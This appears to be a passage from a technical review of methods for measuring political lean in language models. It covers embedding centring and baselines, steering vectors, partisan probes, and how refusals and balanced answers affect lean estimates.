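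Before any rescaling, both corrections remove all of the average bias from the collection used to estimate μ. On other texts, the result depends on the angle φ between their shared direction and the direction of μ, and projection leaves a fraction sin φ of the bias. Ren and colleagues found that changing the prompt could turn the mean direction by 8° to 33°. With a shared component of 0.7, an error of 8° would leave 0.10, which is already as large as the lean in the example, and an error of 33° would leave 0.38. The baseline texts and the answers should therefore be embedded with the same prompt.

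Ren and colleagues tested the corrections on a benchmark of more than 600 tasks. Projection clearly improved classification in 29 of the 38 models and clearly worsened it in none. It beat subtraction for 35 models on retrieval (finding relevant texts) and for 23 on classification. In a closer comparison of five models, these were the changes in average score, in percentage points:

| Model | Length of average | Subtract the mean | Project out the mean direction | Whiten |
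|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| Nomic v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.64 |

The bias can still matter for measuring lean, even though the gains are small. Benchmark tasks mostly depend on which texts are closer to each other than to the rest. A shared component adds a similar amount to every cosine, which changes those comparisons little but directly affects R̄.

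Whitening, in the last column, subtracts the mean and then rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance. It made all five models worse. It magnifies the directions in which texts differ least, which may be mostly noise, and shrinks those in which they differ most. In a collection of political texts, the left–right direction could easily be one of those it shrinks.

A milder version removes only the few directions with the most variance. Parupudi removed ten and measured how well cosine similarity then correlated with the reference labels for pairs of sentences. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42. In the other ten models it fell by 0.014, because their leading directions encoded meaning. Before removing any directions, someone studying lean would need to check that they don't encode stance.

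The fourth option is to use matched pairs, which need no separate baseline corpus. Subtracting one text's embedding from the other's cancels both the shared direction and the topic. If an answer has more of the shared direction than the matched texts do, its score doesn't change as long as the stance direction is perpendicular to the excess. Matched pairs take the most work, but they are the best of the four options for measuring lean because they also set a separate zero for each topic.

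### The centring trap

Subtracting a mean is called centring, and it matters a great deal whose mean it is. If the analyst subtracts the average of the model's own answers, the new average is zero by construction:

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m) = m − m = 0

A model that gives 70 left-wing answers (+1) and 30 right-wing ones (−1) has an average of +0.4. Subtracting this average to centre the data moves the answers to +0.6 and −1.4, so the new average is 0. A strongly partisan model would also average 0 after centring. Rescaling the centred vectors to length 1 may move the average off zero, but it does not reliably restore the lean. This mistake is easy to make because principal component analysis and other standard methods centre the data automatically.

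Centring on the pooled answers of several models is less drastic, but it measures each model only relative to the others. Suppose nine models lean left by 0.1 and a tenth has no lean. The pooled average is 0.09 to the left, so after centring the nine appear to lean left by only 0.01, and the neutral model appears to lean right by 0.09. This could realistically happen, since most published studies place most chat models left of centre. Pooled centring can still show which of two models is further left.

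Rescaling vectors after centring can also distort results. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-analysed 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, who had found that writers given an AI-generated idea produced more similar stories. The effect appeared in the raw embeddings of all three models they tested. When Liu and Shu subtracted the pooled average and rescaled every vector to length 1, the effect reversed in all three. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the pooled average, so subtracting it left them with shorter vectors, and rescaling then magnified what was mostly noise.

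Mild, conventional answers would have the same problem in a study of lean. It is safer to average the answers' embeddings first, subtract the baseline mean from that average, and leave the difference unscaled. The length of that difference is then the size of the lean, plus noise.

Unit vectors whose average has length 0.7 have a total variance of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 around that average, so the average of 100 independent answers is typically off by √(0.51/100) ≈ 0.07. Subtracting the average of a separate baseline of 100 equally varied texts raises the error to 0.10, which is as large as the lean in the example. With 10,000 baseline texts, the error stays at 0.07.

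### Choosing a baseline corpus

Subtracting a baseline removes only what the baseline shares with the answers. Any systematic difference between the two stays in the data and can be mistaken for a lean. Ren and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences because they wanted a general-purpose correction, but subtracting the average embedding of those sentences from a chatbot's political answers would leave the difference between political argument and encyclopaedia text. A sound baseline has to match the answers in topic, length, style and language.

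Text length can have a large effect on the average cosine. An earlier study by Liu had reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while liberals' comments changed far less. Liu and Shu re-examined the roughly six million comments and concluded that the difference came from length. They cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10 words, then kept progressively more, up to 150. In DeBERTa, the model used for the original finding, the average cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968, an increase eight times as large as the reported change among conservatives. In BGE, a model trained to compare texts, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, which raises the resultant length from 0.67 to 0.78. In a third model, mpnet, the average cosine hardly changed.

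They also ran a placebo test, replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length from any month and either camp. The random comments still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Two chatbots with identical politics could differ in the same way if one writes longer answers.

Matching the word count may not be enough. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) joined sentences into longer texts in several ways and found that embeddings crowded together mainly when the meaning changed within a text, and less when the text only got longer. An answer that covers arguments on both sides might therefore have more of the shared direction than an equally long answer that makes one argument.

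The shared component also varies between collections. With mpnet, Liu and Shu found an average cosine of 0.111 between random comments from the two political forums, but 0.02 between answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on subjects from software to travel. These averages correspond to resultant lengths of 0.33 and 0.14. The forums' narrower range of topics probably explains some of the gap, though the collections also differ in style.

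*Style* covers the type of document and who wrote it. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) clustered embeddings of US congressional bill summaries and senators' tweets, and found that some clusters consisted mostly of one source, even though both sources covered the same subjects. Removing the directions that predict the source gave more balanced clusters. If source and stance were correlated, for instance if most of the left-wing texts were tweets, this would also remove stance and make lean harder to measure.

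*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) cites evidence that embeddings also contain directions associated with whether a human or a language model wrote the text. If the baseline is human-written, every chatbot could therefore appear to lean the same way only because its text is machine-written.

Differences between languages are smaller but still matter. Ren and colleagues found a cosine of 0.973 between the mean directions of different languages, which is an angle of about 13°. If the shared component has length 0.7, removing the part along another language's mean direction would leave a remainder of about 0.16.

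One practical baseline is a set of answers for and against each question, written by a language model in the same language and format as the answers under study and of similar length. The two sides must be equal in number and forcefulness. If the left-wing texts are more forceful, the baseline mean shifts to the left, and a neutral model will appear to lean right. A version of Liu and Shu's placebo can check the rest of the procedure. It replaces each real answer with a baseline text of the same topic and length, choosing the side by coin toss, and repeats the whole analysis. If the result is clearly above the noise floor, the procedure itself is creating a lean.

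## Steering vectors and political directions inside models

Researchers subtract a model's activations on one text from its activations on a matched text, and use the average difference across pairs as a steering vector to shift the model's behaviour. Whether this vector can reveal a lean depends on how well the average represents the individual differences and on whether the model's output follows its activations.

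### Steering vectors as resultants

Suppose a dataset has n questions, each with one answer that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. Let dᵢ be the activation for the first answer to question i minus the activation for the second. The most common steering vector is the plain average:

s = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Each difference has a length ℓᵢ and a direction uᵢ, which is a unit vector, so this is the same as

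s = (ℓ₁u₁ + ℓ₂u₂ + … + ℓₙuₙ) / n

The steering vector s is therefore a resultant in which the direction of each difference is weighted by that difference's length. Dividing the length of s by the average ℓ gives a weighted R̄, which equals the ordinary R̄ when all the differences are equally long.

The lengths of the differences can affect the direction of their average. If two differences are each (1, 0) and a third is (0, 3), their average points to 56°. If each difference is first scaled to length 1, the average points to 27°.

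*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* compares directions computed with and without length weights. If the differences, scaled to unit length, follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the unweighted direction is the best estimate. In Llama 2 chat models, the two directions nearly coincided from the middle layers onward, even with only six pairs of answers. The paper suggests that anisotropy may be the reason, since vectors in a narrow cone have almost the same average direction whatever their weights. The two directions would also nearly coincide if the differences were similar in length.

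The paper also tested the first principal component, the axis along which the data vary most. In two steering tests, from "male" to "female" and from lowercase to uppercase, this component moved the model's predictions the wrong way, while the sum of unit differences moved them the right way. A principal component needs a separate step to set its sign because it defines only an axis, whereas a resultant already has a sign.

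### Cosine agreement and reliability

Cosine agreement measures how well a steering vector represents the differences behind it. It is the average cosine between each difference and s:

cosine agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, s) = R̄ cos δ

Here R̄ is the mean resultant length of the unit differences, and δ is the angle between s and their mean direction. If all the differences are equally long, δ is 0, so cosine agreement equals R̄ and has the same noise floor, about 0.06 for 250 pairs.

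Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether cosine agreement predicts how well steering works. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets on a chatbot's personality, its political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous behaviours. They tested only Llama 2 7B Chat, which is now old. For each dataset, they made a steering vector from 250 questions, tried it on 500 others, and measured the change in the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour.

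On average, steering moved preferences in the intended direction, but it moved them the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher cosine agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The individual differences pointed roughly along the steering vector in the six datasets where steering worked best, but were much more scattered in the six where it worked worst, with some at right angles to the vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour.

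High cosine agreement does not guarantee that the shared direction represents the intended behaviour. If the matching answer were always "yes" and the other always "no", the differences could agree closely only because they all contain the difference between those two words. As with the word "never" in matched embeddings, a balanced design would make "yes" and "no" the matching answer equally often.

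Braun and colleagues also made each vector in seven ways. They varied whether the prompt already contained an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. None of the seven was clearly best. Vectors made from the same questions in different ways had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 with each other (angles of 86° to 31°). Drawing a new sample of 200 to 500 questions in the same format hardly changed a vector, with cosines above 0.99 (angles below about 8°).

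Resampling the questions would therefore give a narrow confidence cone, even though a new prompt format could turn the direction by 30° or more. Vectors nearly at right angles to each other also steered about equally well, so successful steering does not show that a vector is the one direction that represents a behaviour. Abootorabi and colleagues' results support this, since their optimised vectors changed answers without following Schwartz's circle.

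### Newer evidence on steerability

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this work to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. It used 38 datasets (26 on personality, 5 on truthfulness and 7 on safety) and defined steerability as the slope of the line relating steering strength to the model's average preference for the target answer.

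The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations for answers with and without the behaviour. Across all models, datasets and layers, SNR had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability and accounted for about 58% of its variation. Cosine agreement predicted steerability nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 in the individual models. Its correlation was still 0.65 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets.

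The two predictors are closely related. If the two answers in a pair vary independently and the differences have equal length, then in a large sample

R̄² = SNR / (1 + SNR)

so an SNR of 1/3 corresponds to an R̄ of 0.5. In practice, the answers in a pair share a question, and subtracting them cancels some of the variation that SNR counts as noise. R̄ can then be higher than this formula gives.

Real models have no known true direction to check against, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations from a chosen direction plus other features acting as noise. SNR and cosine agreement correlated at 0.91 and 0.90 with how closely the steering vector matched the chosen direction. They were only weakly related (−0.33) to the number of noise features. This supports the idea that steering fails when the average misses the underlying direction, but Bhattarai and Alhanai note that their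 evidence from real models is correlational. They also tested only multiple-choice answers.

An average direction can be estimated very precisely and still describe few of the cases behind it. If 250 differences of equal length have a cosine agreement of 0.5, a typical difference is about 60° from the steering vector, but sampling error turns the vector itself by only about 6°. A political direction can therefore have a narrow confidence cone even when many topics point elsewhere. A study that infers a lean from activations should also report the cosine agreement and the share of topics whose own difference points away from the average.

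### Probes for political perspective

A probe is a simple model that predicts a label from activations. A linear probe gives each activation coordinate a weight, and the weights together define a direction in activation space.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three older open models to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians. These were the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress, including replacements. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the text, to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score. These scores, which political scientists calculate from voting records, run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads.

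For politicians left out of the training, the ranking from the best head in each model had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.86 with their actual scores. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. Non-linear probes did about as well, which suggests that a linear direction captures most of the information about ideology in the activations.

Party alone accounts for much of that correlation. If two parties are equal in size and do not overlap in ideology, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered politicians at random within each would get a correlation of 0.75. The probes exceeded that, so they probably also captured some differences within parties.

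The probes trained on politicians also generalized to news outlets. When Kim and colleagues prompted Llama 2 to write like various outlets, the probes' rankings of the outlets' slant had a correlation of 0.80 with published ratings. The researchers could also use the directions to steer the models' text towards either side. Because the prompts named the politician or outlet to imitate, the probes' accuracy shows that a model represents the perspective it is simulating, but not which perspective it takes when nobody assigns one.

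Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, probed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for party rather than ideology, using 190,491 real tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023 rather than imitated text. Probes were close to chance in the first layers and became accurate from about layer 14 of 32. At layer 18, a random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.945), or 93.5% in cross-validation. The two parties' average scores were almost two standard deviations apart. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4% of the time.

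The difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activations had an AUROC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this score and a trained probe's as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. That may be right, but the same gap could appear if partisanship occupied only one. Suppose one coordinate of an activation is party (+1 or −1) plus topic, and a second coordinate is topic alone. The two parties' average activations then differ only in the first coordinate, where variation in topic blurs the difference. A trained probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which leaves only party and separates the tweets perfectly.

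This kind of probe is reliable only if the second coordinate still represents topic. In text unlike tweets, that coordinate might change for some other reason, which would change the partisan score even if the politics stayed the same.

Tam also used 150 prompts to test whether the direction affects what the model writes. Pushing activations towards one party often reversed the stance of the text, as it did for public health insurance. It also led the model to attribute invented statements to real politicians and experts. But some pushes had the opposite of the intended effect. When the topic was enlarging the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced criticism of the idea, and the rightward push produced a passage that called a larger court constitutional. Removing the direction did not make the text reliably neutral. The model still gave a conservative answer on public health insurance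 and a left-leaning one on repealing Obamacare.

### Four dimensions instead of one axis

Both of those studies use a single American left–right axis. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that such an axis can mix up different ideas. They divided politics into four dimensions: economic (equality or markets), diplomatic (global or national), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition). They then had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements based on 970 news headlines, and compared three ways of finding a direction in eight open models. These are the average accuracies for six of the models, taking the best layer each time:

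| Model | Mean difference | First principal component | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 75% | 53% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Gemma 1B | 64% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 66% | 95% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 54% | 95% |

The probe did best in every model, as it did for Tam, though the mean difference did nearly as well in the larger ones. Because GPT-4o wrote all the statements, the probes may partly detect how it words left-wing and right-wing views. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested Llama 3 8B on statements from two political quizzes. Probes trained on separate dimensions stayed accurate, but one trained on a single left–right axis became less accurate.

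In an early layer of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 of 32, the correlation was −0.17. The early figure deserves some caution because it comes from principal components, the least accurate of the three methods.

If the four dimensions are at right angles inside a model, a consistent lean can look weak, as it can with text embeddings. A model that took the left-wing side on all four would have an R̄ of 0.5 across dimensions, which is exactly the noise floor for four random directions.

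In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues also steered the models. They pushed Mistral 7B to the right on a prompt about higher taxes on the rich and recorded the most likely next words at each layer. These words became negative in the middle layers, but in the last two layers they changed to the start of a noncommittal reply. A direction in the middle of a model can therefore differ from the position in its final answer. Stronger steering moved the model's longer answers further but made them less coherent.

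### Steering to reduce bias

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used steering to make models more neutral. They computed political directions for DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B from Political Compass statements in English, Urdu and Punjabi. One method applied a direction at a single layer, and the other applied a weighted average of five layers' directions.

| Method | Reduction in social bias | Reduction in economic bias |
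|---|---|---|
| Average of five layers | About 50% | Under 5% |
| Single layer | Under 5% | 28–30% at best |

Neither method worked well on both axes, and the five-layer average made answers to Punjabi economic prompts worse. The bias measure is also crude. It counts words such as "equality" and "redistribute" for the left and "traditional" and "free market" for the right, then divides the difference by the total. An answer that attacks the free market therefore counts as right-wing, and an answer with none of the listed words scores 0. Steering could lower the score just by making a model use fewer political words.

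The choice of pairs may have weakened the directions too. Nadeem and colleagues kept only pairs of opposing statements whose embeddings had a cosine below 0.15. But a statement and its direct opposite usually have very similar embeddings, as Blair and colleagues found, so this filter probably favoured pairs about different subjects. Subtracting one side of such a pair from the other would leave a difference in subject as well as in stance.

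### A Republican score with balanced text

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a political direction reveals a lean. Tam applied the partisan direction from the congressional tweets to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and to the Instruct version, which also had alignment training to follow instructions and match human preferences. Both models were given 84 unfinished sentences on contested policies, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking steak. Each sentence's score is the projection of its layer 18 activation onto the partisan direction, with positive scores on the Republican side.

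| Model | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.101 | 0.235 | −0.500 | 1.253 |
| Instruct | 0.169 | 0.070 | −0.011 | 0.388 |

Almost all of the Instruct model's scores are positive. If 83 of the 84 are, their signs have an R̄ of 82/84 ≈ 0.98, against a noise floor of 0.11, and treating them as independent answers would give a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. The model's average score is also higher than the Republican tweets' average of 0.080. Taken at face value, the scores would show an extremely consistent Republican lean.

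But the text shows no such lean. The Instruct model described abortion access as a complex topic and began to list arguments on each side. It introduced the Heritage Foundation as a conservative think tank and then listed its positions. The base model continued the Heritage Foundation sentence in the foundation's own voice and used "we" when continuing the one about the American Civil Liberties Union. It called public health insurance for all a disaster, but also called Donald Trump's presidency a disaster for the environment.

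Comparing signs also ranks the two models in the wrong order. If the base model's scores are roughly bell-shaped, about two-thirds are positive, which gives an R̄ of about 0.33. The Instruct model would therefore appear to lean three times as consistently, although its text is much more balanced. This happens because its scores vary less around a positive average, so fewer are negative.

Tam used a sparse autoencoder to find out where that average comes from. This network approximates each activation as a constant plus a few features from a large dictionary. The constant, which is the same for every prompt, contributes 0.114 of the 0.169, or 68%. The features contribute 0.041, and the remaining 0.013 is error. Most of the features' net contribution comes from one that responds to numbered lists, citations and a formal style. Of the 20 tweets that activated it most, 18 were Republican. Five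 features that clearly represent partisan policy arguments were inactive on all 84 prompts.

The congressional tweets averaged −0.086 for Democrats and 0.080 for Republicans, so no mixture of them can average 0.114, the constant that Tam describes as their average position. The other terms must therefore be negative on average for the tweets, whereas they are positive for the 84 prompts. This suggests that the score is high partly because the prompts and the Instruct model's style are unlike tweets, which would still support Tam's view that the offset is not political.

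The apparent lean depends heavily on where zero is. The following figures assume bell-shaped scores with the same standard deviation throughout:

| What counts as zero | Average score | Share positive | R̄ of the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe's own zero | 0.169 | 99% | 0.98 |
| After subtracting the constant | 0.055 | 78% | 0.57 |
| After also subtracting the formal-style feature | 0.022 | 63% | 0.25 |

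Even the last R̄ is above the noise floor, and there is no evidence that its zero is politically neutral. The same model's scores on non-political prompts would be a better baseline, because they would include the constant and the formal style but no stance.

### What the comparison with the base model can show

Tam trained the probe only on the Instruct model and warns that the base model's scores may not have the same partisan meaning. The base average of 0.101 is therefore not evidence of a Republican lean before alignment training. Some of the base model's individual scores do match the text, such as 1.253 for the Heritage Foundation and −0.500 for the American Civil Liberties Union. But only a probe trained on the base model could show how well the scores match the text in general.

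The narrower spread may not be specific to politics either. Across the 84 prompts, the Instruct model used 244 different features and the base model used 706, so the Instruct model's activations may vary less in many directions, including the partisan one. Measuring the spread along unrelated directions would test this.

Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan direction in place but cuts its connection to the output. As evidence, Tam pushed the base and Instruct models along individual policy features on 12 prompts. The base model's text became partisan, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. But in *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam changed the Instruct model's stance by pushing along the whole partisan direction. The single-feature pushes moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as an equal push along the whole direction, so alignment training may weaken the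 connection rather than cut it.

Tam supports the finding of balanced text with examples rather than ratings from independent readers. A text that presents both sides can still emphasize one more than the other, and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that models leaned left when they measured this emphasis. Tam suggests that earlier findings of a left lean may come from forced-choice questionnaires, but Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study and Rozado's both found a left lean in free text.

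### How context changes the directions

A political direction can also change with the role a model plays. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Tam also used. They recorded the model's activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes, each from the average difference between ten pairs of opposing words. They measured where each common word fell on the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes under four conditions.

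| Instruction to the model | Correlation between "liberal" and "good" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Answer as a helpful assistant | 0.21 |
| Answer as a liberal Democrat | 0.75 |
| Answer as a conservative Republican | −0.79 |

A one-sentence instruction could reverse the relationship. The changes were similar in eight models and resembled the differences between word vectors trained on liberal and on conservative texts. The axes also helped predict behaviour. When Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis, the effect on its judgements along another depended on how the two axes were aligned under the current instruction.

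They also trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, without assigning the model a role. The probes were 94–99% accurate on new uncontroversial statements but gave partisan results on controversial ones. Across three types of probe, the median probability that conservative moral positions were acceptable was 3–21% when the model played a liberal and 67–97% when it played a conservative. The probes were the same in both cases, so the model's activations for the same statements must have changed.

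When the model had no assigned role, the truth probes classified most liberal claims as true, and the model tended to endorse liberal positions when asked. Some of those claims, such as ones about climate change, are well supported by evidence, so these results don't measure lean alone. Still, one model scored as Republican on Tam's direction, leaned liberal on the truth probes and gave balanced answers to open-ended prompts.

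These results are compatible because each measures something different. A projection shows that an activation contains information that separated two groups in the probe's training data. That information may concern the author of a tweet, a politician the model is imitating or the style of a reply. The projection alone does not show whether the model favours either side, or whether later layers use the information.

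A direct test would compare the projections with the text on each topic. The Instruct model's scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, so independent raters could check whether its answers become more Republican as the score rises. If they don't, the direction is not a useful measure of the model's lean, however accurately it classifies tweets. If the ratings do rise with the score, researchers could use the fitted relationship to find the score that corresponds to balanced text and replace the probe's arbitrary zero with it.

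## What can produce a resultant near zero

An R̄ near zero means that a set of unit vectors has nearly cancelled out, but it does not show why. Suppose someone puts the same 100 topics to five models, several times each, and every R̄ comes out at the noise floor. The models could still behave very differently:

- One sets out the arguments on both sides of every topic and favours neither, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did in Tam's examples.
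- One refuses to answer.
- One picks options at random, or always picks the option in the same position, whatever the statement is about.
- One takes firm left-wing positions on half of the topics and equally firm right-wing positions on the other half.
- One responds to the content of each question but changes sides when someone repeats or rewords it.

A user who asks about a single topic would get an overview from the balanced model and a one-sided answer from the model with opposing positions.

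Real models near the centre of the Political Compass also differ in how much of it they cover when given roles. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had 27 models write short essays on the test's statements and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate how far each essay agreed. GPT-4 scored (−0.6, −0.5) and DeepSeek-v2 scored (−0.7, 0.1), which are 0.6 points apart. The researchers then gave each model eight extreme roles, such as left-wing authoritarian, and measured how much of the compass its positions covered. GPT-4 covered 45.1% and DeepSeek-v2 covered 5.6%. DeepSeek-v2 therefore stayed near the centre in almost every role, though the area alone does not show whether it did so by hedging, refusing or ignoring the role.

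### Splitting repeated answers into three parts

Asking about each topic several times helps to separate these causes. Suppose there are K topics with T answers each, and every answer is a unit vector. Let mₖ be the average of the answers on topic k, and m the average of all the answers. Then

1 = ‖m‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖mₖ − m‖² + (1/K) Σ (1 − ‖mₖ‖²)

or, in words,

1 = R̄² + variation between topics + variation within topics.

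The 1 is the average squared length of the answers. Variation between topics measures how far the topic averages lie from the overall average. Variation within topics measures how much the repeated answers on one topic differ from each other.

This is the standard way to split a variance into groups. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, applied it to the activations of six older language models, grouping them by word or word fragment instead of by topic. They did not scale the vectors to length 1, so the left side of their equation is the average squared length instead of 1.

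Here are the three parts for three simple models, assuming a very large number of repeats:

| Model | R̄² | Between topics | Within topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left on 70 topics, always right on 30 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Always left on 50 topics, always right on 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks a side at random every time | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 70–30 model's overall average is 0.4. The left-wing topics are 0.6 away from it and the right-wing topics are 1.4 away, so the variation between topics is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.84.

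The 50–50 model and the random model have the same R̄, so the Rayleigh test cannot distinguish them. On a single left–right axis, the Bingham test cannot either, because both models' answers lie at the same two ends. Only repeating the questions can distinguish them, because the 50–50 model answers each question consistently and the random model does not.

### Correcting for a small number of repeats

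With few repeats, random answers do not cancel completely within a topic. The average of T random answers has a squared length of about 1/T, so about 1/T of the variation moves from "within topics" to "between topics". With ten repeats, the random model scores about 0.1 between topics and 0.9 within them. With two repeats, it scores about 0.5 on each. With one answer per topic, it scores about 1 and 0, the same as a model with firm opposing positions, so a researcher who asks each question only once cannot distinguish the two models.

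The correction multiplies the observed variation within topics by T/(T − 1). For the random model with ten repeats, this gives 0.9 × 10/9 = 1. This is the same as applying the formula for c̄ to the repeats on each topic instead of to the topics.

The correction matters most when the answers on a topic are inconsistent. If the true resultant length for a topic is ρ, the squared length calculated from T repeats is too high by (1 − ρ²)/T on average. With ten repeats, a true squared length of 0 therefore becomes 0.10 on average, while 0.81 becomes only about 0.83. *Effect of amplitude correlations on coherence in the local field potential* shows this pattern in brain recordings from two monkeys, with averages of 31 and 22 trials per condition. The corrected and uncorrected measures were very similar except near zero.

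R̄² needs a correction too, because a finite list of topics rarely cancels exactly. If A is the average of the observed ‖mₖ‖², then

(K R̄² − A) / (K − 1)

is the average dot product between answers to different topics. For the 70–30 model this is (16 − 1)/99 ≈ 0.15 instead of 0.16. The corrected variation between topics is whatever remains after subtracting the other two parts from 1.

The topic averages should keep their own lengths in these formulas. If each were scaled to length 1, a topic that splits six to four would count as much as one on which all ten answers agree. A topic with five left-wing and five right-wing answers could not be scaled at all, because its average is 0 and has no direction.

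### Why balance and refusals come first

The three parts add up to 1 only because every answer has length 1, which assumes that every answer takes a side. Suppose a model gives balanced answers on all 100 topics, and its scores, measured with matched texts for and against each proposal, fall between −0.02 and +0.02. Scaling turns each score into −1 or +1. If the small offsets come from the wording of the matched texts, they will be the same in every repeat. If half the topics score −1 and half score +1, the decomposition gives 0 + 1 + 0, so the balanced model looks the same as one that leans strongly in opposite directions on different topics.

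Refusals cause different errors depending on the method. If an analyst embeds whole answers, a model that writes "I don't take positions on political issues" every time may have an R̄ close to 1. With matched texts, the same sentence falls near the midpoint and gets an arbitrary sign. On a multiple-choice questionnaire, a refusal usually becomes missing data, so the lean covers only the topics the model answered.

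The solution is to label each answer before scaling it and give balanced answers and refusals a length of 0. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's version of the identity allows this, because it works for vectors of any length. The average squared length is then the share of answers that take a side, so

1 = share balanced + share refused + R̄² + variation between topics + variation within topics.

Suppose a model consistently takes the left-wing side on 20 topics and the right-wing side on 20, gives balanced answers on 50 and refuses to answer on 10. Its five numbers are 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.4 and 0. Dropping the 60 topics on which it takes no side would leave 0, 1 and 0, and hide the fact that it most often gives balanced answers.

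Refusals can make up most of the data. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B how far they agreed with 105 statements on US politics. The models answered in free text, and another model sorted the answers into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time and Llama 55.02%. Versions that Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned to be liberal or conservative avoided one 0.42% to 12.56% of the time.

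Wachter and colleagues therefore modelled avoidance separately from the side a model takes when it does answer. They conclude that off-the-shelf models are less biased than earlier studies suggested. That fairly describes how often these two old models took a side. But ChatGPT gave a usable position on only about 8 of the 105 statements per run. The noise floor for 8 answers is 0.35, so one run gives little evidence of which side ChatGPT favours.

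The refusal rate also depends on the task. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 newer models to write short passages on political topics instead of giving their own opinions. Only 790 of about 74,000 passages were refusals, or roughly 1%.

Some studies combine all answers that take no side into a single rate. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on six workplace questions, such as whether men or women make better leaders. They asked about each claim and its mirror image in 12 languages and scored the 43,200 responses from −2 to +2. They also reported how many responses scored 0, because a near-zero average can come from abstention or from opposing answers. But their "neutral" label covers refusals, claims that the matter is subjective and answers that present both sides, so it does not distinguish refusals from balanced answers.

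A software error also showed why unusable answers need their own category. The scoring program recorded 4.92% of the responses as neutral when the model had in fact disagreed in Russian, Arabic, Bengali or French, which pulled scores towards zero. Guey and colleagues found and corrected the error.

A model can also average zero by rejecting both claims in a mirrored pair. If it rejects "men make better leaders" and "women make better leaders", it scores −1 on one and +1 on the other after the signs are aligned. Rejecting both may be a consistent, balanced position, but an average of 0 with a neutrality rate of 0 makes the model seem to have changed sides. An analyst should label the pair together and check that the model doesn't simply disagree with everything.

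### Telling centrism from noise on the Political Compass

Debevc and colleagues examined whether models that score near the centre of the Political Compass really hold centrist positions. They had eight models, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, answer the questionnaire with no assigned role, as a centrist, and as a supporter of each of the compass's four quadrants.

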